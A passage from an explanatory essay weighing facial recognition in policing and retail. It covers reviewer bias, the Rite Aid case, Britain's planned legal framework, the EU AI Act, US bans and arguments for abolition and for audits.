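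The right people, properly trained, can improve a review, but practice alone doesn't seem to help. The pictures were also better than a frame from a shop camera.

The software's answer also affects the reviewer. In 2020 John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin, of the Homeland Security test programme, asked 376 volunteers to rate how sure they were that two photographs showed the same person. Some pairs came with a label giving an earlier decision, "same" or "different". The label shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they believed it came from a computer or another person. They needed less convincing to agree with the label, but were no worse at telling the pairs apart.

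Scores and personal details have a similar effect. In another experiment, 149 people compared a picture of an offender with three candidates from a pretend search. The experimenters randomly gave each candidate a high, medium or low confidence score. In a second task, they randomly assigned personal details instead, such as a record of similar crimes. People tended to think that the candidate with the high score or the criminal record looked most like the offender, and wrongly identified that candidate most often. A British operator sees both kinds of hint at once, because the search returns a ranked list made entirely of custody photographs.

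These are laboratory tasks with little at stake, and a detective with more time may do better. But FAS gives another reason for doubt, which is that the software is now often more accurate than people and its remaining mistakes occur on hard cases. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90 percent of the wrong faces in an ordinary training exercise. If the software's mistakes are close lookalikes and the reviewer rejects only half of them, 50 of every 100 will get through instead of 10.

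Russell Webster's *Facial recognition technology in policing* (2026) notes the case of an Asian man whom British police wrongly arrested in January 2026 after a facial recognition match. According to press reports, they suspected him of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited, about 100 miles from his home. The force said that officers had made their own visual assessment of the footage after the match. If so, their check did not catch the error.

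Human review is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds, though it is still worth having. An examiner who doesn't see the score or the name can rule out many bad candidates, but can't use a blurred picture to tell two very similar people apart. For that, police need evidence unrelated to the face, which they didn't gather in Detroit and Fargo.

### Rite Aid

Shops can act on a match without a magistrate's approval. From 2012 to 2020 the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran live facial recognition in some of its stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. Staff built the watchlist largely from security camera stills and phone photos, many of them poor quality. When the system flagged a match, employees got an alert on their phones, often with an instruction to approach the customer or make them leave.

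In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards. The agency said that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, had trained staff badly and had failed to track false positives. Over five days, a single picture on the watchlist set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. These alerts could not all have been correct, but each employee saw only one. In one store, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

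FAS also reports that false positives were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid had put the cameras there more often, too. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have the system as the rest.

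Rite Aid settled without a trial, so no court tested these claims. The company disputed them, saying it had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores and had ended it more than three years earlier. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures it had collected, along with any software developed from them. Rite Aid went bankrupt and closed its last stores in October 2025, more than three years before the ban was due to end.

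## Better accuracy, legal limits or refusal: the competing proposals

At this year's Notting Hill Carnival, live facial recognition cameras helped London police find and stop 86 registered sex offenders. Officers arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or the rules on keeping police informed, according to the Home Office, which counts the operation as a success. Even if the software identified everyone correctly, police stopped 79 people they had no reason to arrest.

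Many people will find that acceptable, given who was on the list. Better software wouldn't have changed it, although better software or a more careful detective would have kept Robert Williams out of a cell. The dispute over what to do about facial recognition becomes clearer if we ask what objection would remain to a system that made very few errors, and equally few for every group.

### What accuracy leaves untouched

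In the year to September 2025 the Met scanned more than three million faces and got 2,077 alerts. If it had used the national passport file as its watchlist, the same cameras and software, with the same error rates, would have produced close to three million identifications, each with a time and a place. Whether the system searches for wanted people or records where everyone goes depends on the watchlist and on whether police delete the scans that don't match it.

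Watchlists also grow when they are used for new purposes. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes Home Office documents on using live cameras for administrative immigration enforcement, as opposed to criminal investigations. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in Home Office records could get people wrongly flagged. Even a correct face match would not fix those errors. As quoted in TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told the BBC that she wouldn't expect the cameras to be used over an unpaid parking fine, but no specific law ruled that out at the time.

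Governments that use facial recognition against their opponents need it to be accurate. Moscow police correctly identified Nikolay Glukhin when they arrested him on the metro for his protest with a cardboard figure.

### The case for improving it and using it

Defenders of facial recognition first point to how quickly its error rates are falling. In some evaluations of cooperative settings, such as passport checks, error rates have roughly halved every two years, according to FAS. At that pace, an error rate of 1 percent would fall to about 0.03 percent in a decade. FAS also estimates that 131 million Americans use facial recognition every day, mostly to unlock a phone or open a banking app. Accuracy has also improved in searches with security camera pictures, but it started lower and is harder to measure.

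Facial recognition also helps find suspects and missing children. FAS reports that the FBI and the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children identified or arrested 68 trafficking suspects in 2023, and that aid workers have used the technology to identify refugee children separated from their families. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children in a 2018 trial. That figure needs care, because Indian newspapers reported that Delhi police told a court the same year that the software was right about 2 percent of the time. Shabana Mahmood, the British home secretary, calls facial recognition the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals since DNA matching.

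Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) that bans and moratoria stop governments from gathering the evidence they need to write good rules. In Gikay's view, if Britain had accepted the calls for a ban, police would not have made more than 900 arrests in a single year, and nobody would have commissioned the independent tests for bias. Gikay compares the opposition to earlier campaigns against CCTV, which most people now regard as indispensable for solving crimes.

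Gikay, who would rule out facial recognition for some minor offences, also wants an independent regulator, outside approval for riskier deployments, and a single place for people to complain. But Gikay expects opponents who fail to win a ban to propose safeguards so strict that the technology becomes useless.

The argument is right that some things only show up in use. British inspectors found that investigators mistake a lead for evidence, which no laboratory test would have shown. The argument is weaker on what Britain has learned. The National Physical Laboratory used volunteers to test the program that searches custody photographs, and it could have done so even if police had never used it. Tests with volunteers can't show whether the cameras reduce crime. For that, police need to compare places with cameras and similar places without them. The Home Office says that offences linked to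 violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent in Croydon during the pilot, but neither that figure nor the fall in overall crime there comes with a comparison area. Law Gazette reported that an academic study published in December 2025 found that live trials by police in Britain and elsewhere in Europe lacked rigorous oversight. Police could have tossed a coin to decide which of two similar town centres got the van. A ban would have prevented that experiment, but police didn't run it even though they were allowed to use the cameras.

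Even a good experiment would measure only benefits and errors, so it wouldn't settle how many correct stops like those at the carnival are worth one arrest.

### Britain's plan

England and Wales have no law written for police facial recognition. Forces rely on their general powers, data protection law and human rights law. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully against Ed Bridges, a Cardiff civil liberties campaigner. This was partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Forces then wrote tighter policies. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Met's policy, ruling that it "contains adequate and lawful constraints", according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. One of the two claimants was Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner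 whom the Met's cameras had wrongly identified.

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced its plans for the Police Reform Bill. The bill would create a single independent watchdog, which could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force that breaks the rules. Any technology that police use would have to undergo rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Police use would have to be proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning that officers believe wanted people could be in the area. Ministers would write one legal code of practice for the police and another for businesses. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the formal response to its consultation, adds that the framework should help police adopt new surveillance technologies.

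The test for deployment may be very easy to pass. Suppose a watchlist has 10,000 names, and each person on it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of walking through a given square on a given day. The chance that at least one of them will is about 63 percent, so an officer could truthfully say on any day, about almost any busy place, that wanted people could be there. Twelve campaign groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, proposed in June 2026 that police should have to show that the particular person they are looking for could be there. Computer Weekly reports that the groups would allow live cameras only to respond to a threat to life, to look for suspects in serious crimes, and to find missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking. A judge or another independent authority would approve each deployment, and police would have to try other ways of finding the person first. Under those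 conditions, police could hardly ever send out a van to look for 10,000 people. Gikay would see this as the unworkable standard the submission warned about, while the groups want police to stop using the cameras as an everyday tool.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, is closer to the government's position. Its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports police use that is lawful, proportionate and transparent. *Government consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), a response by academics at PROBabLE Futures, recommends making it an offence to use these technologies unless the user meets the legal conditions, as Britain already does for intercepting phone calls. An officer who ignored the conditions would then risk prosecution as well as a warning from a regulator.

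William Webster, the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the proposals of 4 November in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said that live facial recognition conflicts directly with rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. He listed questions the plan leaves open, including how to measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a given use is acceptable, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch (2026) said later that month that the promises "increasingly ring hollow", because the Met had just put handheld scanners on the streets. The group wants police to halt new deployments until Parliament has passed a law.

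The order of events supports Chaggar. By June 2026, 13 of 43 forces had used live cameras. The government announced more money for them in January, before its consultation had closed, and has since paid to triple the number of vans. The consultation received 1,261 responses through the online form and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In mid-November, Parliament had not yet received the bill. Scotland's government says it will settle the law first, as Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026) reports. When a law arrives after the vans, strict rules take away something police have come to rely on. Police tend to resist that, as chiefs did when they reversed the higher threshold in 2024.

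### The European Union's rules

Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposes that Britain follow the model of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act forbids some uses of facial recognition, however well the software works, and places conditions on others.

| Use | Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Police identifying people live in public places | Forbidden, with exceptions | In force since February 2025 |
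| Building a face database by untargeted copying from the web or CCTV | Forbidden | In force since February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Forbidden, except for medical or safety reasons | In force since February 2025 |
| Sorting individuals by race, religion, politics, union membership or sexual orientation from their bodies | Forbidden, with an exception for police data | In force since February 2025 |
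| Inferring emotions elsewhere, including by police | Allowed as "high-risk", with duties such as testing and human oversight | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Police searching recorded images for a suspect | Allowed as "high-risk", with approval from a court or independent authority in most cases | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |

The exceptions for live use resemble what the twelve British groups want. Police may look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and may respond to an imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism. They may also look for suspects in sixteen listed kinds of crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must approve each use, within 24 hours if police start in an emergency, and a country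 must first pass its own law permitting the exceptions. Checking a traveller against their own passport doesn't count as identification, so airport gates are unaffected.

Under these rules, London's cameras could not have looked for the sex offender in Lewisham whom officers caught with a private browser, or for the 86 people at the carnival. Police did not suspect any of them of a listed crime when adding them to the watchlist. This is a drawback of the European model, and its supporters should acknowledge it. The Act also prevents lists from growing more casually, because a minister who wanted to add parking fines would have to change EU law.

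The gaps in the EU AI Act are mostly in its definitions. "Real-time" covers short delays, but police who film a march and search the footage a week later fall under the looser rules for recorded images, which don't apply yet. Hungary could have used this method to carry out its threat to fine people who went to Budapest Pride. The ban on sorting people by race would cover a "Uyghur alarm" in a shop, but it doesn't stop police from labelling or filtering face data that they hold lawfully, and the whole Act excludes national security. The ban's list of categories omits sex and age, so the gender classifiers tested in *Gender Shades* would remain legal. Gikay points out that the Act also doesn't forbid police from using emotion recognition, the technique with perhaps the weakest scientific basis.

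The other worry is that companies outside the EU may ignore the Act's clear ban on copying faces from the web. French, Italian and Greek regulators had each fined Clearview €20 million under data protection law well before the Act, and the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

Legal limits sometimes work. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that Britain could not keep the DNA of people it had never convicted. Parliament then set deadlines for deletion in a 2012 act, and within about a year the authorities had deleted more than 1.7 million profiles. The High Court ruled on custody photographs in 2012 too, but Parliament set no similar deadlines for them, and police still hold large numbers that they shouldn't. This suggests that the Police Reform Bill should set the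 deadline itself rather than leave it to a code of practice.

### American bans, and how some of them ended

The United States has no general federal law on police facial recognition, so cities and states have passed their own. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its agencies from using the technology. More than a dozen others followed, including Boston in 2020. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Vermont banned nearly all police use in 2020, and Maine allowed only narrow exceptions from 2021.

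Several of these measures didn't last. California legislators let a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020 but dropped it in July 2022, after killings had risen sharply, and let police use the technology to search for suspects in violent crimes. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using it without the state legislature's approval, and the following year it allowed them to use it under conditions.

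Police can also get around bans and limits. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five facial recognition searches for them since the city's ban, none of which found a match. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans officers had received live alerts from a private camera network for two years, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police chief had paused the alerts shortly before the report.

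Defenders of facial recognition would say this shows that bans become unpopular when crime rises, which is partly true. But the bans that survived still had an effect. Five requests in five years is very few for a city the size of San Francisco, and a police force that breaks a ban faces a scandal over a search that would otherwise be routine.

A 2008 Illinois law requires private companies to get people's consent before collecting scans of their faces, and lets anyone affected sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case in 2021, and that November it said it would shut down its face-tagging system and delete more than a billion stored templates. The law doesn't apply to government agencies in the state, including the police.

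### The case for refusal

Luke Stark compared facial recognition to plutonium in a 2019 essay. Stark argues that the technology is toxic whatever its makers intend, because it turns faces into numbers that people can sort, and sorting by bodily features is how societies have built racial categories. Stark sees a few legitimate uses for it, but would control it as strictly as nuclear material and keep it away from almost everyone.

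Stark's comparison of facial recognition to plutonium fails on supply. Governments can control plutonium because it is rare and difficult to make, but anyone can download a good face network for free. The argument can still hold if the aim is to restrict use rather than code. A government can't easily stop a student from running the software on a laptop, but it can stop its own police from buying cameras and its own passport office from handing over photographs. Stark's view also seems to treat the 131 million Americans who use facial recognition on their phones each day as handlers of a toxic substance, though most of them would struggle to say how it harms them.

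In a 2018 essay, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called facial recognition "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". People can't easily hide or change their faces, and cameras can capture them from a distance without anyone noticing. The cameras are already up and governments already have the named photographs, so a police force could track everyone's faces by connecting what exists, whereas tracking everyone's fingerprints would require building a new system. Hartzog and Selinger therefore distrust rules such as warrants, because once the rules allow that connection, officials can gradually loosen the conditions.

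This is a slippery-slope argument, and its opponents can point to the DNA database, where limits became stricter over time, though DNA, unlike a face, has to be collected with a swab. The evidence on faces mostly favours Hartzog and Selinger. US states collected licence photographs to license drivers and police now search them, British police search passport pictures far more often than they used to, and watchlists have expanded to people whom nobody is seeking to arrest, all without new cameras. But given what happened in New Orleans and Virginia, the argument doesn't show that a total ban would hold any better than a limit, since the same voters and the same crime wave affect both.

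Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* stops just short of proposing a ban. It calls facial recognition "in and of itself, a disproportionate interference" with people's rights, but would allow it in exceptional cases, each approved by an independent body.

Other critics opposed the campaign for better accuracy itself. In 2017 Nabil Hassein, a programmer and organiser, answered Joy Buolamwini's early work in an essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*. Hassein saw no reason to help the state recognise Black people more reliably when police and prisons already treated them unjustly. Zoé Samudzi, a sociologist and writer, made the same point in the *Daily Beast* in 2019, denying that it is progress to make Black people equally visible to software that others will use against them. Both considered an accurate system with equal error rates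 across groups worse than an inaccurate one.

Software that represents a group badly crowds its members' embeddings together, so police looking for one Black woman can get a match to another, as happened to Porcha Woodruff. Being left out of the training set therefore protects people from being correctly identified but makes them more likely to be misidentified. Which effect matters more depends on who runs the cameras, so a Uyghur in Xinjiang has good reason to prefer bad software, though a shopper in Detroit may not.

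Hassein and Samudzi can answer that they asked people to work on getting rid of the software instead of improving it, and never asked police to use bad software. Buolamwini has since moved closer to their position and campaigned for a halt to police use. The remaining disagreement is about what to do in the meantime, because if police keep searching with the software, faults left in place will hurt people.

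Da Hora, who objects to turning faces into embeddings, gives the most complete answer to the question about equal errors. She argues that an institution wrongs people when it treats a string of numbers as the authority on who they are, so even a system that made no errors would wrong everyone it processed. She concludes that people should refuse such numbers as a basis for rights and access. One of her alternatives is a credential that people hold themselves. A government signs a digital statement, such as "over 18" or "entitled to housing benefit", and the holder keeps it on a phone or a card. When an office needs to know, the holder shows only that statement, and the office checks the signature without needing a photograph. The technology exists, and EU governments are due to offer their residents a similar digital wallet by the end of 2026.

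Credentials can replace verification when someone wants to prove who they are, but not the search for a robber, who won't present one. Da Hora could reply that police solved robberies before 2014 by other means. That is true, but they left some unsolved that a search would now solve, and abolition would leave the victims of such robberies worse off. Da Hora also applies the same diagnosis to credit scores, automated hiring and software that predicts where crimes will happen. Someone who thinks a credit score is a tolerable way to decide on a loan therefore needs a further reason to single out facial recognition. The reasons Hartzog and Selinger give, about cameras and photographs already in place, are more useful for that than the embedding.

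### How an audit restrains and how it permits

Both the improvers and the abolitionists have an interest in audits, and the record partly supports each side. *Gender Shades* and the follow-up test of Amazon's service helped make bias the public reason for halting facial recognition. In June 2020, during the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it would no longer sell general-purpose facial recognition and that it opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition service for a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until Congress passed a law grounded in human rights.

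Six years later the results look modest. In 2021 Amazon extended its pause until further notice. In January 2024 Bloomberg found that the US Department of Justice had listed an FBI project using Rekognition to look for things like weapons and nudity in seized images. Amazon said this didn't break its promise, which was about matching faces. The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported in 2023 that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office to build a platform on which officials would match fingerprints and, later, faces. IBM said the work was not mass surveillance and was consistent with its 2020 letter. Congress has not passed the law that Microsoft asked for.

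The moratoria also did not include NEC, Cognitec, Idemia or Corsight, the main suppliers, whose software British police use to search or scan faces. Still, journalists could hold a company to its promise, and police in the United States could not simply use Rekognition to match faces once Amazon had prohibited it.

South Wales Police lost in court to Ed Bridges partly because it had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the NEC software on volunteers and reported in 2023 that differences between groups were not statistically significant above a certain threshold. The force went back to using its cameras. The ruling protected people by forcing police to choose a safer threshold, but it also led to a laboratory report that police could cite against later complaints of bias.

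Legislators can make passing an audit a condition of police use. Virginia's 2022 act lets police use a program if NIST has found that it recognises at least 98 percent of people correctly in a relevant test, with little variation between groups. That score counts only the genuine matches a program finds, leaving out the strangers it wrongly returns. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, Cognitec's program found 99 percent of people at the setting where one search in ten for a Black woman returned a stranger. A program can therefore meet the 98 percent requirement and still lead police to the wrong person. The act requires small differences between groups but doesn't say how small, or in which kind of error.

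The Home Office now says that its new program for custody photographs is "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". In its report on Idemia's program, the laboratory said that the errors disappeared only within a certain range of thresholds, and that below it Black women had more false positives than white women. "Without bias" is a fair summary only if police set the threshold within that range and keep it there when the pictures are poor, a condition the Home Office leaves out.

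Regulators' audits can also both criticise police use of facial recognition and support it. The Information Commissioner's Office examined five forces and found that they needed to make significant improvements. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, notes that the regulator presents such work as a way to build the public trust the technology needs to flourish. Opponents of any police use might fairly question why a privacy regulator has that goal.

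Essex Police suspended its live facial recognition cameras in March 2026 after testing raised concerns about accuracy and bias. Computer Weekly reports that a Cambridge study that month found the technology correctly identified men more often than women, and Black participants more often than other groups. A Black person on a watchlist is therefore more likely to be caught than a white person on the same list. Engineers could fix this by making the software identify white people just as reliably, but that would make more people easier to find.

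In the 2024 episode with the national database, police knew of the bias but restored the lower threshold anyway. Liberty (2025) asked the government to stop the rollout when this became public, and the government carried on. In Essex, and in South Wales after Bridges, someone was willing or able to stop the system once the problem was found, whereas the police chiefs answered only to themselves. The proposed watchdog could change that if Parliament lets it seek an injunction over poor test results as well as broken rules. It would have less to offer critics whose objection isn't about errors, because laboratory tests can't determine whether police should be looking for someone in the first place.
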